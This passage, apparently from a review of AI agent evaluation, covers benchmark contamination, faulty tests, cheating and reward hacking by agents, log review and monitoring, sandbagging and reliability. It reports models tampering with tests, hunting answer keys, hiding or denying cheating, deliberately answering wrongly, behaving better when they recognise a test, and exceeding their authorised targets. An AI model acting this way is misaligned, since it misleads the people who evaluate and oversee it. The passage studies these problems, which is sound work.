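This is strong evidence that all three models had seen at least some of the benchmark in training. It doesn't show how much that raised their scores, because OpenAI published no count of the tasks each model could recall. On 23 February 2026 the company announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores, and it advised other developers to do the same.

Some of the benchmark's tests have the opposite fault and accept incorrect repairs. Earlier research cited by Zhu and colleagues found that agents had passed 5.2% of the Verified tasks without a correct repair. This made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong, because neighbouring agents had such similar scores. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) deliberately searched for incorrect repairs and found one that passed in 28.5% of 49 sampled tasks. Among tasks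 of similar difficulty, models scored 14 points higher on those with weak tests. METR found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that a project's maintainers apply a higher standard than passing even a sound set of tests.

### Can scores be corrected for memory?

Anthropic reported its 93.9% after OpenAI's withdrawal and argued that memorisation did not explain it. In the safety document for Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes using a Claude model to compare every repair with the reference solution and estimate the probability that the tested model had memorised that solution. The estimate was based on signs such as identical comments and excluded similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any of the compared models showed signs of memorisation and recalculated the scores.

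At its reference setting, the filter removed 8 to 15% of the problems in each of three SWE-bench versions. Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, originally 13 points on the Verified set and 24 on SWE-bench Pro, shrank by at most 3.5 points. The lead remained substantial at every other setting. Anthropic acknowledges that Mythos Preview had probably memorised some of the harder problems.

The filter is good at catching copied code, but it would probably miss OpenAI's `edit_only` example. A model that has memorized only the name of a parameter can write the rest of the repair itself, and the result doesn't have to resemble the reference solution. Anthropic also compared only its own models, so the check provides little evidence about whether Mythos Preview would still lead other companies' models after filtering. Stronger support for Anthropic's conclusion comes from the model's similar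 gains on internal benchmarks that were in nobody's training data, though outsiders can't inspect those benchmarks.

In the Hacker News thread, one commenter found Anthropic's analysis fairly convincing for models that developers have not tuned heavily to the benchmark. Another replied that one can trust a difference between 40% and 90%, but not one between 90% and 93%. That seems about right, because a three-point gap is only 15 of the 500 tasks, and 82 tasks are known to be flawed. A model could easily gain 15 tasks by remembering solutions or guessing a name correctly. CAISI continued to use SWE-bench Verified to evaluate Chinese models in May and July 2026, where gaps of about 12 points were still informative.

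### The replacements

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the next day, used Claude to audit 100 randomly chosen tasks. The problem it found most often was tests that were too lenient. For example, one task is to let people register for a forum with an invitation and no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address, so an agent could pass without adding the feature.

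On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then ran its own audit, in which an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents and a supervising researcher judged 200 of these broken, while teams of five engineers, reviewing them separately, judged 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. The engineers did not review the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so the true share could be higher.

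A model can score 80% on a benchmark with 30% broken tasks because not every fault lowers scores. Overly strict tests and missing requirements do, but tests that cover too little, which the engineers named as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, raise them. Determining whether a given model's 80% is too high or too low requires checking its results task by task.

In May 2026, the data company Datacurve offered another replacement, DeepSWE. According to Epoch AI, Datacurve wrote its 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models could not have learned the solutions from the projects' code. The graders check how the program behaves and don't require a particular implementation. GPT-5.5 scored 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, although the same models had similar scores on older tests.

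VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve also audited SWE-bench Pro and found wrong verdicts on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. Datacurve had a rival benchmark, DeepSWE, to promote, but the finding is plausible because OpenAI's audit also criticized SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI had previously recommended. DeepSWE needed changes too. Since version 1.1, Datacurve has copied each agent's finished work into a clean environment before grading it, so that nothing else the agent did to its own environment can affect the tests.

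### Terminal-Bench and hidden ability

The corrections to Terminal-Bench show how a faulty benchmark can hide ability. Version 2.1, released on 6 May, repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, or 31% (Terminal-Bench, 2026). (The project's dataset page puts the number at 26.) Nine tasks relied on outside resources that had changed since the benchmark came out. Eight allowed too little time, memory or other resources for at least one good approach to finish reliably. Others had instructions that contradicted the tests. For example, one task asked for a database query in PostgreSQL but tested for one in Spark SQL.

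Most agents the maintainers tested did better on the new version. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, 12.1%, and each task could now be solved by at least one agent. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re compared 19 agents on both versions. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the order of the agents barely changed (rank correlation 0.958). A buyer who used version 2.0 to choose between agents would usually have chosen the same one as with the new version, but would have underestimated what it could do.

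The gaps between models can still change. Anthropic reran Mythos Preview with the repairs and about four times as much time per task, and its score rose from 82% to 92.1%. GPT-5.4's score rose from 68.3% to 75.3%, so Mythos Preview's lead grew by three points. Anyone who saw only the two Mythos Preview scores might mistake the ten-point correction for progress, a confusion that Albayaydh and colleagues warn against.

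Many of the repairs began as reports from users, and work by Z.ai contributed to 11 of the 28. Developers have much more reason to report tasks that wrongly fail their models than tasks that wrongly pass them. If a benchmark relies on complaints, each correction could therefore make it easier to pass.

Terminal-Bench now guards against this by running three special agents on each new or altered task, according to its *Continuous Benchmarks*. One submits the reference solution and should get full marks, one does nothing and should get none, and one is told to cheat and should fail. The do-nothing agent would have exposed the fault in tau-bench immediately.

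The maintainers also number versions by what evaluators must do with old results. If the task or its resources change, evaluators must run the agents again. If only the grader changes, they can regrade the saved work, and if only the documentation changes, they can keep the old scores. Terminal-Bench 4.0 required new runs because the maintainers had removed eight tasks and raised the time limit to eight hours.

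### Scoring on the live web

Developers could choose much of the scoring method on WebVoyager, a benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites. Its creators have not kept it up to date. Akkil and colleagues had two people review every task and compared how developers had run the test. They found 11 kinds of problem. More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of which have passed, so nobody can book the hotel or flight. The answers to about 15% of the tasks are well-known facts or can be found with a simple search.

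Each developer dealt with such problems differently.

| Agent | Tasks | Who graded | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | All 643 | One person per task | 73.2% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | Removed 8, made others easier | A program | 85.8% |
| Browser Use | Removed 55 as "impossible" | A program, with people rechecking failures | 89% |
| Project Mariner | Removed an unstated number | Three people per task, by majority | 83.5% |
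| OpenAI's Operator | Removed an unstated number | Not stated | 87% |

Akkil and colleagues say that many of the tasks Browser Use removed were merely difficult. Skyvern changed a task from finding a five-star cookie recipe to finding one with at least 4.5 stars. Agent-E's developers counted a task as failed if a CAPTCHA blocked the agent, but most other developers did not report how they handled such cases.

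Browser Use's method of rechecking only the attempts graded as failures biases the score upwards. Suppose an agent completes 70 of 100 tasks, and the grading program misjudges 20% of the successes and 20% of the failures. It passes 56 of the 70 successes and 6 of the 30 failures, for a score of 62%. People who recheck the 38 attempts it marked as failures will restore the 14 successes among them, but no one rechecks the 6 failures that passed. The final score is 76%, six points too high.

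Akkil and colleagues wrote 535 tasks to replace WebVoyager. The tasks have dates that update automatically, required websites and written criteria for success. Two people graded each attempt and agreed 95.9% of the time. OpenAI's Operator scored 68.6% on these tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager.

The 18-point gap doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated, because the new version drops easy tasks, adds harder ones and fails an agent that finds the right answer on the wrong website. Some of the authors also work for Emergence AI, which makes its own web agent. But the comparison makes the 87% hard to interpret, since OpenAI did not say which tasks it removed or how it graded the rest. Operator's results also varied widely by website, from 100% on Apple's to 35% on Booking.com, so an overall score is a poor guide to how well it would work for any particular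 use.

Akkil and colleagues recommend human graders because earlier research found that automatic graders' verdicts differed from people's on 20 to 40% of WebVoyager tasks. More recent graders seem better. In *TeleGen* (October 2026), a study of AI-built web applications, one person judged 60 cases without seeing the verdicts of a WebVoyager-based grader, and agreed with it on 54. People also disagree with each other. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) measured agreement on whether a task had succeeded using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Its automatic grader scored 0.58 against human verdicts, and pairs of people scored 0.53 to 0.57. When people disagree this much, clearer criteria for success would probably help more than a better grader.

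### Detecting and avoiding contamination

Contamination can inflate a benchmark score, whether the model saw the answers in training or finds them online during the test. Evaluators can guard against online lookup by blocking websites, as Moonshot did for Humanity's Last Exam, or by cutting the agent off from the internet, as Datacurve does. Contamination from training is harder to rule out. Even a search of the training data may not show whether the score is wrong, because finding a match doesn't prove that it is.

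Anthropic found that its training data contained most of the questions and answers from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. It then altered 100 questions so that the correct answers changed but the difficulty stayed about the same, for instance by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that relied on memory should do worse on the altered questions. Mythos Preview and two competitors' models all did better on them, so memory probably contributed little to their original scores.

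A closed-book test can give a rough upper bound on how much memorisation contributes to a score. BrowseComp asks agents to find obscure facts on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it with search tools and 24.0% without tools or thinking. Some of its longer answers involved deduction, so Anthropic considers the 15.1% it scored on short answers a better upper bound on memorisation.

Recall tests like OpenAI's are most useful when a model recites the solution, which shows that the model has seen it. A model that fails to recite the solution may still remember enough of it to help. The SWE-bench (2025) site describes a simpler check that anyone with the agents' submissions can run. It removes the comments and searches each submission for an exact copy of the reference solution, so it also misses partial memories.

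Using tasks newer than the model avoids the risk that it trained on them. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place after Mythos Preview's training data ended, and the model scored 97.6%, compared with 42.3% for Opus 4.6. New tasks are scarce, though, and they soon stop being new. The Olympiad has only six problems. DeepSWE's tasks were new in May 2026, but Datacurve publishes them with their solutions, so later models may train on them.

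Private tasks stay useful for longer because they are less likely to leak into training data. SWE-bench Pro has a private set of 276 tasks from the code of 18 start-ups, and the software vendor Morph reports that every model does worse on it than on the public set. The gap could be due to contamination of the public tasks or to harder code in the private set.

Outsiders can't check private tasks for faults, including those in METR's suite and CAISI's PortBench. A LessWrong author could find the backwards test in SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read the public tasks. A private benchmark therefore needs outside auditors who are allowed to read the tasks and publish how many are broken. Its owners can also publish old tasks as they replace them, so others can check past scores without seeing the current tasks.

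## Successes obtained by cheating, and how logs reveal them

Auditors can check a benchmark's tasks and graders in advance, but they can't foresee everything an agent will do to pass. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids, instead of solving the task. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* similarly defines it as taking shortcuts that break the rules or go outside the task's scope. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive. OpenAI and many researchers call the same behaviour reward hacking.

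A grader that looks only at test results might pass all of these repairs to the online shop:

- The agent makes only its first edit, and the tests include no order with a voucher. The agent made an honest mistake, and the grader is faulty.
- The agent remembers the repair from its training data. This is contamination.
- The agent moves all the pricing rules into a new file and gets every order right. This is a legitimate solution, even if nobody expected it.
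- The agent changes the tests so that they pass whatever the code does. This is cheating.

Contamination and cheating are harder to tell apart when the agent may browse the web. Samsen Knowledge's *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys* describes a test with 1,266 problems. On nine of them, the model found the answer in public sources to which it had leaked. This is contamination, because an agent that is supposed to search the web does nothing wrong by coming across a leaked answer. On two others, the model guessed that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark, and searched for the answer key. Permission to browse arguably covers this too, but the problems were meant to test research, and finding the key avoids the research, so it seems right to call these two cases cheating. None of the eleven answers shows that the model could have solved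 the problem by itself, so the distinction doesn't matter for the score.

Code repair has a similar borderline case. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions agents on SWE-bench that found the real repair in records of the project's later history, which were still in the test environment. Programmers often consult a project's history, so an agent could come across the repair innocently or go looking for it. Only the log could show which had happened, because the final code would be the same either way.

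Faulty tasks can also lead models to cheat. AISI once gave a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration error. The model kept looking for a workaround and eventually tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from the open internet. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

### METR's estimates for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.4 at first appeared to have a 50% time horizon of roughly 13 hours, but human reviewers found that it had obtained some of its successes by cheating. Counting those as failures lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January 2026, the difference equals almost five months of progress.

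With GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated unusually often, the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest, nearly seven working weeks, would have made Sol a huge advance.

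An invented example shows how a few runs can have such a large effect. Suppose an agent passes 80% of its runs on two-hour tasks. In ten runs on 16-hour tasks, it has four legitimate successes, three failures and three successes obtained by cheating. If the cheating runs count as failures, its success rate on the long tasks is 40%, and a logistic curve through the two rates falls to 50% at 10 hours, which is the agent's time horizon. If the evaluator excludes the cheating runs, the rate is 57% and the horizon is 28 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is 420 hours. Each extra success on the long tasks also flattens the curve, which can push the horizon far beyond the longest task.

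METR fits its curve to many more tasks, but few of them are long, and excluding Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long ones. The resulting interval extends up to 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

All three treatments are open to objection. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved those tasks honestly, although it may not have tried. Counting it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Leaving the runs out makes Sol look too capable if it cheated mainly on tasks that were hard for it. METR considered none of the figures a robust measurement, because the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated the cheating.

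METR still judged that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. So cheating had made the independent measurement so unreliable that METR had to rely partly on OpenAI's own figures.

METR believes that the harness's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Models may misbehave much less in ordinary use. Transformer reports that when OpenAI tested Sol on real coding tasks from its employees, the model did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400.

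### What a final score leaves out

An evaluator who records only whether an agent passed each task can miss cheating and many other things. Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agents' logs and compared their findings with reports from METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. They argue that nobody can trust an agent's score without log analysis, the systematic study of what the agent received, did and produced.

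Many of the listed problems make agents look worse than they are. In many evaluations, tool-use errors account for at least half of failed tasks. A scoring bug in METR's HCAST tasks led to a 16% underestimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and overly strict grading of numerical answers on CORE-Bench led to a 17% underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5.

Refusals lower scores too. AISI found that it had been underestimating models' hacking ability because some models refused the tasks. Others stopped engaging without saying why, and the grader counted both as failures. If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks and refuses 20, its score is 60%, but it solved 75% of the tasks it attempted. A customer who would meet the same refusals should use the 60% figure. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without its safeguards should treat it as a lower bound. OpenAI therefore asks evaluators to report how many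 results were affected by refusals.

An agent can also do harm along the way that a passing score doesn't show. In customer-service tests, some agents refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. An agent that fails because of a typing error does much less damage than one that fails by deleting a colleague's work, but each failure counts as one failed task.

To show what logs can add, Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 models on the airline tasks of tau-bench. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks defective: nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. The average pass^5 (success in all five attempts) was 20.8% on the full set and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. That is equivalent to 10.4 tasks on the full set and 10 on the sound tasks, so on average the models passed only 0.4 of the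 25 defective tasks in all five attempts.

However, the correction is itself biased, because the team started with tasks that agents almost never passed and told its AI reviewers to disregard any run that had passed. Much like Browser Use's rechecking on WebVoyager, this procedure can find tasks that wrongly fail an agent but not tasks that wrongly pass one. This matters on tau-bench, where Zhu and colleagues' do-nothing agent passed many of the airline tasks, so the true correction could be smaller.

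The logs also revealed differences between agents with similar scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, a simulated customer pushes the agent to break the airline's rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often. An airline would care about this difference because real customers who learn that persistence works will probably keep pushing.

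Better benchmarks would help, but they are unlikely to replace log analysis. The many audits of SWE-bench and its successors suggest that flaws will remain, and a more capable agent has more ways to find them. How an agent passed a benchmark matters because the result is useful only as a prediction of how the agent will do elsewhere, and an agent that passed by finding an answer key will usually have no key to find there. The method may not matter on a customer's actual task, where the customer gets whatever the agent delivers.

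### How reviewers find cheating in the logs

A METR evaluation produces around 1,000 runs, each with many steps, so people can't read everything closely. METR selects runs for its reviewers using language models, keyword searches and what staff notice. AISI uses a language model to monitor whole logs and individual actions. It revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and estimated how much cheating the monitor missed by testing it on cases that people had already identified.

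Having people check the runs that an automatic monitor flags makes sense because cheating is usually rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs involve cheating, and the monitor flags 90% of these and 5% of the honest runs. It flags 18 cheating runs and 49 honest ones. If the evaluator trusted the flags, most of the runs it disqualified would be honest. If people read all 67 flagged runs, they can clear the 49 honest ones without reading the other 933 runs. To have a chance of finding the two cheating runs that the monitor missed, they would also need to read a random sample of the unflagged runs.

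Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a general question, reading some logs, and gradually turning the question into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. The evaluator should then compare the automatic labels with human ones on logs that were not used to write the rubric. The evaluator should also check whether the behaviour occurred in runs that passed. If nearly all the cheating attempts failed, they are a worrying sign about the model but have hardly raised its score.

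Reviewers often disagree about which tasks are defective. Kirgis and colleagues compared their own judgements of tau-bench tasks with those of a team at Amazon and two language models.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged (of 50) | Flags that matched the team's own | Share of the team's 25 tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon team | 24 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |

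The models missed very little but raised many false alarms, so they are better at choosing what people should read than at making the final decision. The two human teams disagreed on nine of the 50 tasks, so some of the "false alarms" may be real defects. Deciding whether a task is defective differs from deciding whether an agent cheated, but both depend on interpreting instructions that can be ambiguous.

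Asking the model whether it cheated is unreliable. In AISI's tests, models often did not admit to cheating attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Sometimes they acknowledged the action but called it allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. They also often cheated without mentioning it in their chain of thought. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely wrote any reasoning for the action in question, because it decides how much to think before each step. Other models considered whether something would be cheating and then did it anyway. Reviewers therefore need a log of every action and its result, as well as the model's reasoning.

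AISI treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds. It also reads the logs behind its published capability results by hand, and to the best of its knowledge, successful cheating has not inflated those results. It can't be certain, because cheating that both the monitor and the readers missed would look like an ordinary success.

Log analysis also takes time and money. A single log can run to a million tokens, and a language model may have to read it several times while the evaluator refines the rubric. An evaluator with a fixed budget might prefer to pay for more tasks or runs. Kirgis and colleagues reply that reading a log is usually cheaper than producing one, because an agent processes its growing record at every step, whereas the reviewing model reads it only a few times. This seems right about computing costs, but human time is harder to save, and AISI worries that faster release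 schedules will leave outside evaluators too little of it.

Outsiders often can't check the scores in a launch post for cheating this way, because developers seldom publish the logs. Kirgis and colleagues want developers to release them routinely, with restricted access where privacy or trade secrets are at stake.

### Deliberate underperformance

A model could also deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. Apollo Research caught OpenAI's o3 doing this on science questions. In one case, the model reasoned that it should answer incorrectly because performing too well would be penalised.

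Apollo later tested GPT-5.5 in a setting where the model understood that high scores might block its release or lead developers to remove some of its knowledge. According to OpenAI, it still got every answer right on two versions of the test and 99.6% on a third. But in 52% of samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, versus 0% in a comparison condition. GPT-5.5 may have had no tendency to underperform, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised the test's purpose.

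GPT-5.6 Sol was far less likely than GPT-5.5 to mention that it was being tested. Transformer notes that Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or may have recognised them without saying so. Forkast reports that in about 70% of samples from one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, Sol was completely wrong about which behaviour Apollo was measuring.

Sandbagging poses little threat to claims that a model is agentic, since it makes scores too low. Test awareness is a bigger problem, because a model that recognises a test may avoid cheating only while it is being watched.

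### Whether the newest models cheat less

In AISI's study from July 2026, all five models tested, which came from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on hacking tasks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often, which AISI takes as a sign that training details matter more than ability. If so, developers could reduce cheating without making their models less capable.

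After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company built a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra did it 0% of the time. However, OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result doesn't show how Astra behaves in quite different situations.

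Independent results also favour the newer models. On 1 December the safety firm Gray Swan launched a tracker that tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Gray Swan defines cheating broadly enough to include a scenario in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using. Its rates are therefore not comparable with AISI's, so we can't use the two to calculate the improvement since July.

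Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, asks whether reward hacking has ended, and other evidence suggests that it hasn't. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, environments with a deliberately planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But in one environment, adding a single line that described the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

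These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative, but they suggest that a model can have a low cheating rate partly because it recognises when it is being tested. Fable 5.2 did exploit accidental flaws in a Terminal-Bench task, and peralice's impression is that it exploits such flaws about as much as Opus 5.5 does. A model that has learned not to exploit planted flaws may therefore still inflate its scores by exploiting accidental ones in ordinary benchmarks.

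Fable 5.2's description of its solution also misled peralice, who was reading the logs. The description sounded honest, so peralice at first thought the automatic grader had wrongly flagged the solution as cheating. A closer look at the code showed that the numbers in it differed from those in the description, and that the difference mattered.

Cheating may also be getting harder to detect. In its safety document for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and that the model's awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results can show. METR had already written in June that it found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might become more concerned if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. It added that an ordinary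 test before release can't determine whether they have, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

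## Whether results hold in repeated use and real work

An agent that passes a test without cheating has done the task only once, and only in a test. People who hear that an agent can handle their work usually expect it to succeed every time and to produce work that whoever asked for it will accept. Success in one test, success every time and acceptance by the requester are separate claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

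*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a task that a model did once. Mollick asked Claude Fable 5.2 for something impressive to share with his newsletter's readers, and it made a video from that prompt alone. He calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, although he thinks it still falls well behind people in parts of many tasks. One video isn't enough to tell whether the next five would be as good, or whether a client would have paid for it.

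### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 everyday tasks, modelled on the most common kinds of request among some 10.5 million that users of AI assistants had shared for research. The November version covered 12 models and 53,100 attempts, and a December revision raised this to 19 models and 84,600 attempts. All but one of the models ran in five harnesses. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three effort settings.

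The tasks start with a short request and a folder of realistic clutter. In one, the user asks for a single dinner recommendation for a friend and the names of the files that established the budget and timing. The 180 files include an old listing that shows one restaurant as open and an email confirming that it is booked for a private event that evening. Of 846 attempts, 828 produced the right recommendation, but only 220 met all nine grading criteria. Another 518 failed only because they did not name the required files.

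The dinner task has a pass rate of 26% because an attempt passes only if it meets every criterion. The request asked for the files, and a user who had to justify the choice to others would need them, though nearly all the answers would have satisfied someone who just wanted a place to eat. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that omitted information played a part in 51% of all failures in the November data, and that the agent had already collected it in 87% of those cases.

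The table shows results for eight of the models, averaged over harnesses and effort settings. The "repeated" column is the share of passing attempts for which the other two attempts also passed.

| Model | One attempt | All three attempts | Repeated | Estimated cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% | $1.10 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 47.0% | 76% | $0.83 |
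| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 45.8% | 75% | $0.19 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 58.8% | 46.7% | 79% | $0.56 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% | $0.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% | $0.32 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% | $0.36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% | $0.014 |

GPT-6 Astra passed at least once in 75.1% of its sets of three attempts, and passed all three in about half. If every task had been equally hard for it, its 62.5% success rate would have produced at least one pass in 95% of sets and three passes in only 24%. Astra's failures are therefore concentrated in particular tasks, as METR also found in its own data. But one success on a task is not enough to show that Astra can do it reliably, because when it passed an attempt, at least one of the other two failed 22% of the time.

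Part of this inconsistency may come from the grader. GPT-6.1 Sol graded 90 of the tasks, and Koc (2026) acknowledges in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks* that it judged each run only once. People who checked 278 of its decisions on single criteria overturned 16 of its 80 fails and 12 of its 198 passes. Since one mistaken fail on a criterion is enough to fail a correct attempt, such errors can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. Nobody compared the grader with people on whole tasks, so the size of the effect is unknown.

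The study is not fully independent either. Koc works for the OpenClaw Foundation, which makes one of the five harnesses, though that harness came third. GPT-6.1 Sol, which came third among the models, helped develop the tasks as well as grading them, so a bias towards OpenAI's models is harder to rule out.

Overall, the choice of model mattered much more than the choice of harness. Within one harness, the best and worst models were typically 47.9 points apart, while one model's best and worst harnesses were typically 8.3 points apart. Among the five best models, however, the gap was 7.9 points between models and 9.6 points between harnesses, so someone choosing among those five has about as much to gain from picking the right harness as from picking the right model.

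Among the highest-scoring models, price predicted success poorly. GPT-6 Astra cost almost six times as much per attempt as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored only one point higher. Dividing cost by success rate gives about $1.76 per success for Astra and $0.31 for Sol. These estimates use list prices and exclude the cost of checking the work, which could easily exceed both figures.

ShellBench also has newer evidence on whether more thinking helps agents. Eighteen of its 19 models scored higher at their highest effort setting than at their lowest, whereas the Holistic Agent Leaderboard found no gain in most of its comparisons, which used older models. Three of the ShellBench models, from Tencent, Alibaba and Xiaomi, had reasoning switched off at the lowest setting and scored 8 to 12 points higher at the highest. Because the tasks and harnesses stayed the same, this fairly directly supports the premise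 that reasoning carries over to acting.

The one exception, Gemini 4 Carbon, may have had a technical problem. Its score fell most in the harness Pi, where almost 14% of its attempts failed every criterion. Failing every criterion usually suggests that an agent delivered nothing.

Of the attempts that met every correctness criterion, 11.2% failed a safety criterion. On a task about freight charges, 40% of all attempts broke a rule against recommending a duplicate payment, a wrong invoice total or the release of another month's charges. These percentages measure rubric failures rather than harm, but a business could lose money by acting on such advice.

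### Reliability over two years of models

ShellBench compares models that were available at about the same time. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reliability improves as models do, using 15 models released over 24 months, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The tests used 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that an earlier audit had found to be sound. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats, made tools fail at random, and asked the agents how confident they were in their results.

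Their measure of outcome consistency is

*C*<sub>out</sub> = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>t</sub> (2*p̂*<sub>t</sub> − 1)<sup>2</sup>,

where *T* is the number of tasks and *p̂*<sub>t</sub> is the share of runs on task *t* that succeeded. A task that the agent always passes or always fails contributes 1, and a task that it passes exactly half the time contributes 0. Suppose one agent always solves six of ten tasks and never solves the other four. It has a consistency of 1. A second agent solves every task 60% of the time, and over many runs its consistency would be 0.04. (With only five runs per task, chance would raise this to about 0.23 on average.) Both have a success rate of 60%, but a manager can learn which jobs to give to the first.

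Accuracy rose much faster than reliability over the two years. Overall reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Reasoning models were generally more reliable than other models, but this advantage was smaller than their advantage in accuracy. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to approach a task and doesn't always use the same one.

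The agents usually coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. Many did worse when someone reworded the request, for instance from "cancel my subscription" to "end my plan", even though a broken tool seems like the bigger obstacle. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On GAIA, however, it was no better at separating successes from failures, so a reviewer could not use it to decide which results to check.

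The flat trend partly reflects how Rabanser and colleagues calculate overall reliability. They average consistency, robustness and predictability, and most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, which left little room for improvement. The low consistency scores are stronger evidence of a problem. Each benchmark also used only one harness, and the newest models in ShellBench came out after this study.

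Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability should be measured separately from accuracy, because no current agent is close to perfect on realistic tasks and two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They are answering the objection that a separate measure is unnecessary because a perfect agent would succeed every time. ShellBench's results give the objection some support, since the strongest models also repeated their successes most often. Part of that pattern is arithmetic, though, because an agent with a higher chance of success on each attempt will also pass more often on the next two.

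### Would maintainers merge the code?

An agent that passes a test every time may still produce work that nobody wants, because the grader may accept work that the customer would reject. In March 2026 METR measured this difference for SWE-bench Verified by asking four programmers who maintain three of the benchmark's open-source projects whether they would merge agents' repairs into the code. The maintainers reviewed 296 repairs by five models, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's grader, and 47 human repairs that the projects had merged. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

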